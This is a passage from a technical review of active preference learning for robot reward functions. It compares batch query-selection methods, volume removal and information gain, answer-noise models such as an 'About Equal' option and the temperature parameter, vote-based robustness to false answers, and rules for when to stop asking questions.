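All four methods can start from a shortlist. The robot draws 1,000 samples of the reward weights, scores all 500,000 pairs, and keeps the 200 with the highest scores. It then reduces these to ten as follows.

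- **Greedy selection** takes the ten highest scores and ignores any overlap between questions.
- **Medoid selection** sorts the 200 values of $\psi$ into ten clusters by distance and takes the medoid of each cluster, which is the member with the smallest average distance to the others. An ordinary cluster average wouldn't do, because there may be no pair of trajectories with exactly that feature difference.
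- **Boundary medoid selection** first discards every question inside the convex hull of the 200, the shape a rubber sheet would take if stretched around the points. It then clusters the remaining questions and takes the medoids.
- **Successive elimination** finds the two closest questions, drops the one with the lower score, and repeats until ten are left.

The following invented example has six questions, two features and room for three questions in the batch.

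| Question | $\psi$ | Length of $\psi$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| 2 | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| 3 | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| 4 | (2.0, 0.5) | 2.06 | 0.47 |
| 5 | (2.3, 0.9) | 2.47 | 0.46 |
| 6 | (−0.5, 2.0) | 2.06 | 0.45 |

Successive elimination takes three steps:

1. Questions 1 and 2 are closest, at a distance of 0.14. Question 2 has the lower score, so the robot drops it.
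2. Questions 1 and 3 are now closest, at 0.32. The robot drops question 3.
3. Questions 4 and 5 are next, at 0.50. The robot drops question 5.

This leaves questions 1, 4 and 6. Greedy selection would have taken 1, 2 and 3, which all compare nearly identical trajectories. Medoid selection takes question 2, because it lies between 1 and 3, along with question 6 and either 4 or 5. This method ignores the scores once the shortlist is complete, so it can miss the best question. Boundary medoid selection discards 2 and 3, which lie inside the hull, and takes 1, 6 and either 4 or 5.

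The distance these methods use can let the same question into a batch twice. Swapping the two options in a question changes $\psi$ to $-\psi$, but the person is still asked the same thing. The two versions are far apart under the papers' distance measure, so a batch chosen for diversity can contain both. They also get the same score, so they are equally likely to make the shortlist.

### How the methods compared

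The fairest test was the linear system, where the continuous optimiser could reach any $\psi$. Over ten runs, one-at-a-time selection learned the most per question, random questions learned the least, and the batch methods fell in between. From worst to best, the batch methods were greedy, medoids, boundary medoids and successive elimination.

The last three were significantly better than greedy selection, and successive elimination was significantly better than medoid selection (p < 0.05 in each case). The other differences were weaker (p < 0.13). Bıyık and Sadigh ran these tests over the ten runs and nine different numbers of questions. If they treated these results as 90 separate measurements, the p-values are too low, because a run that is ahead after 40 questions will usually still be ahead after 50.

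Among the other tasks, successive elimination did best in ball-tossing and in driving a car up a hill, and the batch methods were hard to tell apart in the rest. One-at-a-time selection did worse than the batch methods in the lunar-lander and ball-tossing tasks, probably because its optimiser got stuck. Those two results favour searching a pool, but they aren't evidence against asking one question at a time.

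Ten people then answered 150 questions each in the driving and ball-tossing tasks, with the questions chosen by successive elimination in batches of ten. About 70 answers were enough for sensible driving in a scene with the speed fixed, and about 100 for reasonable convergence in ball-tossing. The robot learned that people's preferences differed in the ball-tossing task. Three people preferred the nearer basket, and some of those who preferred the farther one would rather see the ball thrown too far than land in the nearer basket.

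Driving preferences were much more alike, but *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, which reports the same study again, adds that participants were told to aim for safe and efficient driving. Some of the agreement may come from those instructions. The study shows that batches work with real people, but without a comparison group it can't show how many extra questions they require.

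### What the guarantee allows for

Bıyık and Sadigh prove a version of the earlier convergence guarantee for batches of $b$ questions, in which $b \ln(1/\epsilon)$ replaces $\ln(1/\epsilon)$. To guarantee removing 95% of the volume that the best adaptive strategy removes, a robot using batches of ten needs 30 times as many questions as that strategy, compared with three times as many if it chooses questions one at a time.

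Greedy selection and successive elimination both keep the highest-scoring question, because a question is dropped only when another scores higher. Each batch therefore removes at least as much volume as that question would alone. The proof assumes that the other nine questions remove nothing, which produces the factor of $b$.

This is very pessimistic, because nine more answers will nearly always remove some volume. It also means the guarantee doesn't depend on how diverse the questions are. Greedy selection and successive elimination have the same bound, even though greedy selection came last among the batch methods in the linear system and successive elimination came first. A robot that added nine copies of the best question would also have that bound. The guarantee doesn't cover medoid selection, because medoid selection can drop the highest-scoring question.

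### Which score did the robot maximise?

Bıyık and Sadigh write the objective of the batch problem as the conditional entropy of the answers given the weights, $\mathcal{H}(I_1, \ldots, I_b \mid w)$. Read literally, this is the average answer noise, the term that information gain subtracts. A robot that maximised it would choose the questions people find hardest to answer. It would rank the four queries from the earlier example with the identical options first and the two most useful queries, C and D, last.

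The rest of the paper rules out this reading. In the answer model, each answer depends only on its own question and the weights. The joint noise of a batch is therefore the sum of the noise in its questions, and taking the ten noisiest questions would be optimal. But Bıyık and Sadigh say that the joint problem needs an exhaustive search and that the independence assumed by greedy selection isn't valid. Both statements make sense only if they meant the entropy of the predicted answers, averaged over the belief, because those answers aren't independent.

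They also define greedy selection as taking the questions that score highest under their volume-removal formula, which ranks two-option questions in the same order as predicted-answer entropy. In the 2022 dissertation, Bıyık describes the batch work as using volume removal. The robot therefore almost certainly used volume removal, and "given $w$" is best read as "given the current samples of $w$". This evidence doesn't show whether the robot used the softmax or the clipped likelihood.

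With the softmax, choosing questions in batches still has the flaw of favouring identical options. Ten questions, each with two identical options, have ten unpredictable answers, so their joint entropy is 10 bits, the maximum for ten two-option questions.

### Do diverse batches contain easier questions?

The diversity step may have partly protected the 2018 robot from this flaw. This is an inference from the geometry, and none of the batch experiments tested it.

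All questions with identical options have $\psi = 0$, so the diversity methods treat them as duplicates, and successive elimination keeps at most one. Questions with nearly identical options are also limited, because if every two questions in a batch are at least a distance $d$ apart, at most one can be closer than $d/2$ to zero. The rest have longer feature differences, which tend to produce larger reward gaps and easier choices. In the six-question example, a person with weights of length 1 would pick the better option at most 61% of the time in any of the three questions that greedy selection chose, but up to 89% of the time in questions 4 and 6, which successive elimination kept.

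Boundary medoid selection should favour questions far from zero even more strongly. Because swapped questions have equal scores, the shortlist surrounds zero roughly evenly, so questions near zero lie inside the hull and the robot discards them. Bıyık and Sadigh's illustration of the four methods fits this account. Greedy selection takes five points near the centre, where they say the entropy is high, while the other methods choose more widely spread points.

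A 2026 statistical review gives another reason to expect a benefit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) concludes that a comparison is informative when its feature difference is large and its answer isn't close to certain. In the two-option softmax model, one answer adds

$$p(1-p)\,\psi\psi^{\top}$$

to the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the answers pin down the weights. Here $p$ is the probability of picking the first option. Identical options make $p(1-p)$ as large as possible, but $\psi\psi^{\top}$ is zero. Volume removal rewards an unpredictable answer and ignores the length of $\psi$, so spreading the questions out supplies some of what the score leaves out.

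The protection is incomplete because successive elimination always keeps the top scorer, so one question in ten can still be useless. The shortlist also limits the diversity step. If a four-feature pool were spread evenly through a ball and the shortlist contained the 200 shortest feature differences, none would exceed 14% of the maximum length, and the robot could only choose the least similar of 200 near-identical pairs. A long feature difference doesn't guarantee an easy question either, since two very different trajectories can have the same total reward.

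The better results for diverse batches don't prove the point, because avoiding repetition would also explain them. Counting wrong answers under each batch method would help separate the two explanations. Bıyık and colleagues counted wrong answers for single questions in *Asking Easy Questions*.

### Determinantal point processes

The 2018 methods treat score and distance in separate steps. *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes* (Bıyık, Anari and colleagues, 2019) combines them in a single formula. A determinantal point process is a probability distribution over subsets that gives higher probability to subsets whose members differ.

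The robot first measures the similarity of every two questions on the shortlist:

$$S_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\|\psi_i - \psi_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This is 1 for questions with the same $\psi$ and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by $\sigma$. Writing $s_i$ for the score of question $i$, the robot then builds a table with entries $L_{ij} = s_i^{\gamma} S_{ij}\, s_j^{\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ sets how much the scores count. (This leaves out an extra parameter that doesn't affect the method used in the experiments.) The probability of a batch is proportional to the determinant of the part of the table that belongs to its questions. For two questions, the determinant is

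$$s_i^{2\gamma} s_j^{2\gamma} \left(1 - S_{ij}^2\right),$$

so it is large when both scores are high and the questions are dissimilar, and zero when they have the same $\psi$. Geometrically, each question is an arrow whose length comes from its score, and similar questions point in similar directions. The determinant is the squared volume of the box that the arrows span.

Finding the most probable batch is NP-hard, so the robot builds one greedily. It starts with the highest-scoring question and repeatedly adds the question that gives the largest determinant. With $\sigma = \gamma = 1$ in the six-question example, it starts with question 1. Adding question 2 would give a determinant of 0.0012, while adding question 4 gives 0.054, about 45 times as much. It then adds question 6, giving the same batch as successive elimination.

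Bıyık, Anari and colleagues also devised a slower algorithm with a better theoretical guarantee. Its batch is at least $1/e^k$ times as probable as the best one, where $k$ is the batch size. The guarantee is still weak, since this factor is about 1/22,000 for ten questions. They used the greedy algorithm in their main experiments because it was much faster.

They tested the method with volume removal on the linear system, Driver, Tosser and Fetch. Each task had a pool of 100,000 pairs, batches of ten and 100 simulated people who never made mistakes. After 30 questions, the new method had significantly higher alignment than all four 2018 methods in every task (p < 0.05), except that it tied with successive elimination on the linear system.

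They chose $\gamma$ for each task using another 100 simulated people. The value made little difference, and for Driver they settled on $\gamma = 0$. With this setting, the scores determine which questions make the shortlist, but the robot then chooses from it purely for diversity. This suggests that the scores on the shortlist were too similar to be worth distinguishing.

Bıyık, Anari and colleagues extend the $b \ln(1/\epsilon)$ guarantee to their method on the grounds that it adds the highest-scoring question first. But with $\gamma = 0$, every question is equally good as a starting point, so the proof doesn't cover the setting they used for Driver.

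### Batches chosen by information gain

By 2024, the same group had switched scores. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* sets out to maximise joint information gain, the expected fall in the entropy of the belief after the robot has heard all the answers in the batch:

$$H(w) - \mathbb{E}_{I_1, \ldots, I_k}\big[H(w \mid I_1, \ldots, I_k)\big]$$

This is the right target if the goal is to learn the weights. A repeated question adds little to it and a question with identical options adds nothing, so the target needs no separate measure of diversity. But there are about $2.2 \times 10^{16}$ ways to choose ten questions from a shortlist of 200, and scoring each batch requires averaging over 1,024 possible sets of answers.

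The robot therefore scores each question by its own information gain and uses the batch methods to account for overlap between questions. In the determinantal method, this fixes the flaw in volume removal, whose softmax version would give a question with identical options the longest arrow. Under information gain, such a question scores zero, so its arrow has length zero and any batch containing it has a determinant of zero.

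To test the joint target directly, Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh used simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse batch so that it can escape local peaks. They gave it as much time as the slowest of their own methods. Each method faced the same 100 simulated people, who never made mistakes, with 60 questions per person (90 in the lunar lander). Judged by the area under the alignment curve, the overall order from best to worst was:

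1. the determinantal method
2. successive elimination
3. simulated annealing on joint information gain
4. boundary medoids
5. medoids
6. greedy selection

The determinantal method was significantly better than all the others in four of the five tasks (p < 0.005). In the lunar lander task, successive elimination did best. This time the researchers fixed $\gamma$ at 1 and set $\sigma$ by a simple rule, so the result doesn't depend on tuning these parameters for each task.

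Simulated annealing had time to examine only a tiny fraction of the possible batches, so its third place isn't evidence against joint information gain as a target. The result does show that a distance measure that takes little compute can do better than a short search that tries to maximize the right quantity.

The batch methods took about 3 seconds per question, compared with 36 to 146 seconds when questions were chosen one at a time. As in 2018, the one-at-a-time method used continuous optimisation and did badly in the lunar-lander and ball-tossing tasks. The researchers accept that it would do better with the same pool of questions as the batch methods, but say that scoring the whole pool for each question is too slow. Their timings imply that this would take about 30 seconds per question, which is slow for a person waiting but faster than the one-at-a-time method they tested. In *Asking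 Easy Questions*, the robot did score 500,000 pairs for every question. Without a test of whole-pool scoring on the same tasks, it is unclear how many extra questions batching requires.

Every method in the paper's simulations used information gain, so the paper also can't show that information gain makes better batches than volume removal. Its user study is the 2018 one, which chose questions by volume removal, so it provides no evidence from people about batches chosen by information gain.

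### Batches in later work

Later researchers use batches mainly because labels arrive slowly. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) uses batches of 50 for this reason to train reward models on people's choices between chatbot replies. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, collect batches of trajectory pairs so that people can compare them in parallel.

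Both works draw on optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics that offers another way to keep a batch varied. A common version, D-optimal design, adds up the information matrices $p(1-p)\,\psi\psi^{\top}$ of the questions in a batch and chooses the batch whose total has the largest determinant. A question with two identical options adds nothing to the total. Swapping a question's options leaves its matrix unchanged, so the robot can recognise the two versions as repeats, which it can't do with the distances used in the earlier methods.

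In the experiments in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, a D-optimal design that did not use the answers it collected performed well early on but had difficulty improving further. Uncertainty sampling, which adapted after each batch, started more slowly but eventually did about as well as the paper's own method.

Other methods reduce the wait without batches. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reduces the computation needed to draw samples for large neural-network reward models, which makes it possible for a robot to compute information gain for them. *Asking Smarter Questions* picks one question at a time and uses what the robot learned from earlier demonstrations to make the first few questions more informative.

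## What if people's answers are less reliable than the model assumes?

A robot uses its answer model twice for every question. Before asking, it uses the model to predict how noisy the answer will be, the term that information gain subtracts. Afterward, it uses the model to decide how far the answer should shift its belief. If people make more mistakes than the softmax predicts, or make them on different questions, the robot chooses worse questions and shifts its belief by the wrong amount.

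### An "About Equal" button

To model the "About Equal" answer in a weak query, Bıyık and colleagues adapted a 1977 model by Krishnan. Writing $g$ for the reward of the first option minus the reward of the second, the three probabilities are

$$P(\xi_1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\delta-g}}, \qquad P(\xi_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\delta+g}}, \qquad P(\text{About Equal}) = (e^{2\delta}-1)\,P(\xi_1)\,P(\xi_2).$$

Here $\delta$ is the threshold for noticing a gap. When the gap equals $\delta$, the person picks the better option exactly half the time. When $\delta$ is 0, nobody ever answers "About Equal" and the formula reduces to the softmax. With $\delta = 1$, the value in the experiments, the probabilities are:

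| Reward gap | Picks the better option | "About Equal" | Picks the worse option | Picks the worse option in a strict query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 44% | 18% | 38% |
| 1 | 50% | 38% | 12% | 27% |
| 3 | 88% | 10% | 2% | 5% |

An "About Equal" answer is also informative, because it makes candidates with large reward gaps less likely. In the fast-against-roomy question, the gap is 1.2 for the hurried person and 2.0 in the other direction for the cautious one. The hurried person would answer "About Equal" 35% of the time and the cautious person 22%, so this answer raises the robot's belief in "hurried" from 50% to 61%. This is why discarding these answers slowed the robot's learning in three of the four simulated tasks.

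### Does the button rule out identical clips?

With the threshold at 1, the "About Equal" option stops the trivial query from being volume removal's top choice, but this isn't true for every threshold.

When the two clips are identical, the formula gives "About Equal" a probability of $(e^\delta - 1)/(e^\delta + 1)$ and splits the rest evenly between the clips. Volume removal is highest when the robot assigns all three answers equal probability, which happens for identical clips when $e^\delta = 2$, or $\delta \approx 0.69$. At that threshold, the trivial query of comparing identical clips gets the maximum score of 0.667.

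Showing the same clip twice also gets the highest score of any question at every smaller threshold. No question can make "About Equal" more likely than this one does. If $p$ is the predicted probability of "About Equal", the score is at most $1 - p^2 - (1-p)^2/2$, which rises with $p$ until $p$ reaches one third. When the threshold $\delta$ is below 0.69, $p$ can't get that high, so the robot gets the highest score by making $p$ as large as possible, which means showing the same clip twice.

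When $\delta$ is above 0.69, identical clips produce too many "About Equal" answers, and volume removal gives higher scores to options that differ. With $\delta = 1$, one top-scoring question has a gap of about 1.3 for half the candidates and the same gap in the opposite direction for the other half. Its information gain is 0.28 bits, which is much better than the zero bits from identical clips but less than the 0.76 bits from query C in the four-candidate example with the same button. The button therefore makes volume removal's top-scoring question more useful only if people are fairly willing to press it. Information gain doesn't depend on this, because identical clips score zero at any known threshold.

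### Learning the threshold as well

In practice the threshold $\delta$ is unknown, and some people press "About Equal" more readily than others. Bıyık and colleagues include $\delta$ in the belief alongside the reward weights.

The robot's goal is to learn the weights, and the threshold matters only because it helps to interpret the answers. Scoring questions by how much information they provide about the weights alone requires a fresh set of weight samples for every sampled threshold. With 100 samples of each, the computation per question grows about a hundredfold. The researchers therefore used a score that takes less computation, which counts information about the weights and the threshold together. They acknowledge that this loses some performance.

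The score that is easier to compute also partly brings back the problem of trivial queries, which show the same clip twice. Such a query reveals nothing about the weights, but it shows how readily the person presses "About Equal". If the robot initially treats all thresholds from 0 to 2 as equally likely, a trivial query scores about 0.17 bits, all of it for information about the threshold. A good question scores far more, so the robot is unlikely to start with a trivial query, but it could prefer one later, when it has little left to learn about the weights.

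The approach still worked in a simulation of 100 people, each with a threshold drawn uniformly from 0 to 2. The researchers told the robot only that the threshold couldn't be negative. Weak queries beat strict ones even when the robot didn't have the true threshold, though having it helped. All of these robots chose questions by information gain, so the test doesn't show how well volume removal works for people with thresholds below 0.69, about a third of the group.

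### The temperature parameter

The threshold describes when people decline to choose. How consistently they choose depends on the temperature parameter $\beta$, which multiplies every reward in the softmax:

$$P(\text{person picks } \xi_1 \mid w) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\beta\, w \cdot \psi)}$$

A higher $\beta$ means the person's answers are more reliable, although the parameter's name suggests the opposite. At $\beta = 0$ the person is equally likely to pick either option, and at large $\beta$ they almost always pick the one with the higher reward. The calculations in earlier sections use $\beta = 1$.

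A wrong $\beta$ can change which question looks best. Suppose the robot can ask the fast-against-roomy question, with $\psi = (3, -2)$, or one in which the first trajectory is much faster and the clearance is the same, with $\psi = (5, 0)$. The hurried person has a gap of 4 in the second question, while the cautious person doesn't care about speed and has a gap of 0. The information gains, in bits, are:

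| | $\beta = 0.25$ | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast against roomy: gaps 1.2 and −2.0 | 0.028 | 0.34 | 0.96 |
| Faster, same clearance: gaps 4.0 and 0 | 0.041 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

If a person answers reliably, the most useful question is the one where the two candidates would choose differently, but if they answer very unreliably, it is the one where the candidates' gaps are furthest apart, even if one candidate is indifferent. In the second question, the cautious person chooses either option with equal probability however reliable they are, so that question's information gain can never exceed 0.31 bits.

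In this example, the robot loses a larger share of the available information when it underestimates the person's reliability than when it overestimates it. If the robot assumes $\beta = 0.25$ and the true value is 4, it asks the second question and gets about a third of the information it could have had. If it assumes $\beta = 1$ and the true value is 0.25, it asks the first question and gets about two thirds.

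Overestimating the person's reliability does more damage after the answer arrives. If the person picks the fast trajectory in the first question, a robot that assumes $\beta = 1$ raises its belief in "hurried" from 50% to 87%. If the true value is 0.25, that belief should rise only to 60%. The overconfident robot then chooses later questions to distinguish between the candidates it still considers likely, which may not include the right one.

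*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) tested these two steps separately. The robot could choose among three types of feedback, including demonstrations and comparisons. For each step, choosing queries and interpreting the answers, it used either the correct $\beta$ or a default value. In one setting, where the default understated the simulated person's reliability at comparisons, using the correct value to choose queries was particularly important. In another, where the defaults were all too high, the value used to interpret the answers had a significant effect. This matches the pattern in the two-question example, though choosing among types of feedback is a different problem from choosing among comparisons.

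### Can the robot learn how reliable someone is?

Comparisons alone can't fully separate reliability from preference. The softmax contains only the product of $\beta$ and $w$, so doubling the length of $w$ and halving $\beta$ leaves the probability of every answer unchanged. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating $\beta$ therefore requires a calibration reward, a task where the person's goal is already known. For example, the robot could show several pairs of clips with known differences in speed, ask which clip in each pair is faster, and count the mistakes. This estimate would apply to preferences only if people judge speed about as reliably as they judge what they like.

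In the usual set-up, $w$ can have any length up to 1, and a shorter $w$ makes the answers noisier. The robot can therefore learn that someone is less consistent than the softmax predicts with weights of length 1, but not that they are more consistent, because that would require a longer $w$.

Even the right $\beta$ can't describe every kind of mistake, because the softmax makes the probability of an error shrink toward zero as the reward gap grows. People can also press the wrong button or look away during a clip, even on the easiest question. Suppose a reliable cautious person, with $\beta = 4$, presses "fast" by accident in the fast-against-roomy question. The softmax gives this a probability of 1 in 3,000, so the robot's belief in "cautious" falls from 50% to 0.03%, and the robot needs strong contrary evidence to recover.

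The survey describes a remedy that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, which is to assume a fixed probability of error that doesn't depend on the question. If the robot assumes that 10% of button presses are random, the same slip lowers its belief in "cautious" to only 5%. But the robot then also learns less from correct answers to easy questions.

### Options that are too different

The softmax also assumes that a choice always gets easier as the difference in reward between two options grows. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* that people lose a common basis for comparison when two options are too dissimilar, so their answers become unreliable again.

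Their model gives each person an ideal point, and the person prefers whichever option is nearer to it. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the squared distances from the ideal point to the two options, then

$$P(\text{person picks the first}) = \Phi\left(\frac{d_2 - d_1}{\sigma_0\sqrt{d_1^2 + d_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is an S-shaped curve such as the logistic function and $\sigma_0$ sets the overall noise. The numerator resembles an ordinary reward gap. The denominator comes from assuming that people judge each squared distance with an error proportional to its size, so they judge options far from their ideal less precisely.

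Suppose a delivery robot is learning where along a street to leave a parcel. The person's favourite spot is 2 metres to the right of the robot's best guess. The robot offers two spots, equally far from its guess on either side. The table compares this model, with $\sigma_0 = 0.3$, to a conventional one that multiplies $d_2 - d_1$ by a constant 0.2 before applying the logistic function.

| Distance of each spot from the robot's guess | Distances from the person's favourite | Picks the nearer spot, conventional model | Picks the nearer spot, new model |
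|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 1.9 m and 2.1 m | 54% | 61% |
| 2 m | 0 m and 4 m | 96% | 97% |
| 40 m | 38 m and 42 m | almost 100% | 61% |

In the new model, only the ratio of the two distances matters. A person choosing between spots 38 and 42 metres away is as unsure as one choosing between spots 1.9 and 2.1 metres away. In the conventional model, the answer for the spots at 38 and 42 metres is nearly certain, because that model squares the distances, which widens the gap between them.

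To choose a question, Nadagouda and colleagues maximise information gain in its two-term form. They approximate the belief as a bell curve (in several dimensions) and put the midpoint of the two options at its mean, which makes the predicted answer 50/50. Next they place the options on opposite sides of the mean, along the direction in which the robot is most uncertain. This leaves only the distance $r$ from the mean to each option. As $r$ grows from zero, the options become easier to tell apart, but eventually the noise grows faster than the difference between them. The average noise is therefore lowest at an intermediate distance, roughly

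$$r \approx \sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)},$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance of the belief. If the delivery robot's estimate has a standard deviation of 2 metres, it should offer spots about 2 metres either side of its best guess, and move them closer together as it learns. In practice the best distance also depended on $\sigma_0$, so the researchers used the formula as a starting point for a numerical search.

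This would change the robot's behaviour most at the start. With a linear reward and a softmax, information gain first selects the pair of trajectories whose features differ most. If Nadagouda and colleagues are right, that pair could be one of the hardest to compare. The user study in *Asking Easy Questions* shows that very similar options are hard to compare, but it didn't include moderately different options, so it doesn't settle whether those are easier to compare than the most different ones.

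The experiments in the 2026 paper don't answer this question either. On synthetic data, the new method located the person's ideal point more accurately than random questions or an earlier method of constructing pairs. The earlier method did about as well at the lowest noise level. The researchers acknowledge that the earlier method was designed for a different answer model.

They also used real people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. For three people who had each answered between 837 and 1,874 comparisons, choosing pairs with a shortcut led to predictions about as accurate as those from scoring every available pair, and took much less time. This is good evidence for the shortcut, but the experiment didn't compare the new answer model with the conventional one.

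The last experiment involved tuning three settings of a controller that steers a simulated wheeled robot along a path. The new method had the lowest tracking error in every test, though scoring a pool of candidates sometimes did about as well. The simulated person answered almost perfectly when one path was much better and guessed when the two were similar. This made very different options easy to compare, contrary to the paper's argument that people struggle with them. The method evidently works even when its answer model is wrong in this way, but it remains an assumption that people find such comparisons hard.

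### When people attend to only some features

A single $\beta$ makes a person equally reliable about every feature. Someone watching a robot arm carry coffee past a laptop might judge the tilt of the cup carefully and hardly notice the distance to the laptop. *Asking Smarter Questions* models this by giving each feature its own reliability, which can change from one question to the next. If $\beta_{i,l}$ is the reliability of feature $l$ in question $i$, the reward gap becomes

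$$\sum_l \beta_{i,l}\, w_l\, \psi_l.$$

Setting a feature's reliability to zero removes that feature from the choice. The robot sets the reliability values before asking, rather than learning them from the answers. It then tells the person what to look at, to try to make their answers match those values.

The robot starts with demonstrations, using the variation in them to identify which features the person controlled well and which they neglected. A language model identifies features that are irrelevant to the task. In its starting belief, the robot then keeps what it learned about the well-controlled features, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and pulls the weights of irrelevant ones towards zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the neglected features, so information gain selects questions that vary them. The robot can also tell the person that it is unsure about,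 say, the distance to the laptop and ask them to focus on it. It then sets the reliability of every other feature to zero.

Asking the person to focus on one feature can greatly change how informative a question is. The fast-against-roomy question has an information gain of 0.34 bits when the person considers both features. If the robot asks the person to focus on speed, the gain falls to 0.16 bits, because the cautious person has no basis for choosing. If it asks them to focus on clearance, the gain is only 0.02 bits, because the hurried and cautious people both prefer the roomier trajectory.

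In simulation, the edited starting belief helped most in the early questions. The researchers measured the true reward of the 20 trajectories that the robot ranked highest. The edited belief outperformed the standard one by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, averaged over 20 combinations of neglected features in two tasks. The largest difference was 30.8%, after four questions in one combination.

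Explanations made little difference to a robot that already used the edited belief when two features were neglected. When only one was neglected, that robot's performance with explanations peaked early and then declined. For a robot that used the standard belief, explanations made performance level off at a lower point than without them. The researchers attribute this to answers that provide a lot of information about the neglected features but none about how to balance them against the others. As the weights on the neglected features grow, the limit on the length of $w$ forces the remaining weights to shrink.

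Twelve people then answered ten questions for each of two coffee-carrying tasks under four conditions: with the edited belief, with explanations, with both, and with neither. Each change significantly improved the learned reward, and together they improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. Explanations also made questions easier to answer and lowered the reported workload from about 25 to about 17 on a 100-point scale. The edited belief had no effect on workload.

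Explanations therefore helped people even with the standard belief, where explanations eventually hindered the simulated robot. This may be because the simulated person attended to every feature equally well without prompting, so an explanation could only take information away. Real people may overlook features in a busy scene, and an explanation corrects that. If so, the simulation understates the value of explanations in the first ten questions, though explanations could still become a hindrance in a longer session.

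The study gave the method favourable conditions. The researchers told participants which four objectives to pursue and gave the robot the correct list of neglected features. They also didn't check whether people ignored everything else, as the model assumes. One participant liked balancing the features, and another wasn't sure how much priority to give the feature the robot had named, so a reliability of exactly zero for every other feature is probably wrong for both.

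### Outvoting false answers

The methods described so far require a probability for each kind of mistake. The method in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) requires only a limit on how many answers in a batch can be false. It returns to the original geometry, in which each answer eliminates every candidate that disagrees with it, and applies that geometry to neural-network rewards as well as weighted sums.

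To keep one false answer from eliminating the true reward, Xie and colleagues wait for a batch of $N$ answers and let them vote. A candidate gets one vote for each answer it agrees with, and it survives if it has at least

$$\lfloor (1-\gamma) N \rfloor$$

votes, where $\gamma$ is the largest share of answers that the designer thinks could be false. With $\gamma = 0$, this is the original rule, and a candidate has to agree with every answer. The paper illustrates the rule with a batch of three answers, one of them false, and $\gamma = 1/3$. Four candidates might then fare as follows:

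| Candidate | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 (false) | Votes | Survives the original rule | Survives with $\gamma = 1/3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | agrees | agrees | disagrees | 2 | no | yes |
| Wrong candidate X | agrees | agrees | agrees | 3 | yes | yes |
| Wrong candidate Y | disagrees | agrees | agrees | 2 | no | yes |
| Wrong candidate Z | agrees | disagrees | disagrees | 1 | no | no |

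Voting keeps the true reward among the candidates without identifying the false answer, but each batch eliminates fewer wrong candidates, leaving more for later batches. Suppose a wrong candidate has a 1/2 chance of agreeing with each answer, independently of the others. Under the original rule, it survives a batch of ten with probability 1/1,024. With $\gamma = 0.2$, it needs only eight votes, and the probability rises to 56/1,024.

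The robot chooses questions by checking how evenly a set of surviving candidates splits over which option is better. The score is $4p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share that prefers the first option. This is twice the expected volume removal for people who never make mistakes. Two identical clips score zero because no candidate strictly prefers the first one. The method tolerates wrong answers but isn't designed to avoid the questions that cause them, because the score ignores the size of the preference. A choice between 4.9 and 5.1 m/s can still get the highest score.

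Xie and colleagues compared it with a baseline that fits a softmax answer model to the same kind of data. A simulated person ranked pairs of motions by the true reward, and the researchers flipped some of the answers at random. The figures below are the average true reward over five runs in three control tasks:

| Task | No false answers: softmax | No false answers: voting | 30% false: softmax | 30% false: voting | Using the true reward |
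|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 143.3 | 137.8 | 42.8 | 111.3 | 148.6 |
| Walking | 444.4 | 459.4 | 277.0 | 417.2 | 472.9 |
| Humanoid standing up | 107.0 | 134.7 | 69.3 | 106.5 | 210.1 |

With accurate answers, the two methods performed comparably in the first two tasks. With 30% false answers, voting did much better in all three tasks. But the voting method had an advantage because the researchers set $\gamma$ to the true error rate. The baseline used a fixed temperature and had no fixed probability of error, so the results don't show whether voting would beat a softmax that also allowed for random errors.

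The exact value of $\gamma$ may not matter much, provided it is high enough. In the walking task with 20% false answers, setting $\gamma$ to 30% made little difference, while setting it to zero sharply reduced performance. Xie and colleagues expect higher values to generally require more questions.

The guarantee that the true reward survives depends on the number of false answers in each batch, which is harder to control than the average rate. If each answer has an independent 20% chance of being false, a batch of ten will contain more than two false answers about 32% of the time. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the true reward would have a 2% chance of surviving ten batches. This problem apparently didn't arise in the experiments because a fixed share of the answers was flipped in every batch. A designer working with real people would need a higher $\gamma$, which makes each cut weaker.

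The method also needs far more answers than the robot studies collected. In the walking task, the researchers used 80 batches of ten when every answer was correct and 120 batches when 20% were false. That is 800 to 1,200 questions, compared with 15 per criterion per task in the user studies of *Asking Easy Questions*.

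## When should the robot stop asking?

In the user studies of *Asking Easy Questions*, each person answered 15 questions per criterion because the experimenters had fixed that number beforehand. In the same paper, Bıyık and colleagues proposed a way for the robot to decide for itself. They give every query $Q$ a cost $c(Q)$, and the robot looks for the query with the highest net value:

$$r^* = \max_Q \, \big[ I(w; q) - c(Q) \big]$$

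If $r^*$ is zero or more, the robot asks that query. If it is negative, the robot stops.

Suppose every question has a cost of 0.1 bits. Of the four questions in the earlier example, C has a net value of 0.61 bits and D has 0.47, so either is worth asking. B (−0.09) and A (−0.1) have negative net values, so a robot with only those two left would stop. Costs can also change which question the robot asks first. If C took longer to answer and its cost were 0.15 bits higher than D's, the robot would start with D.

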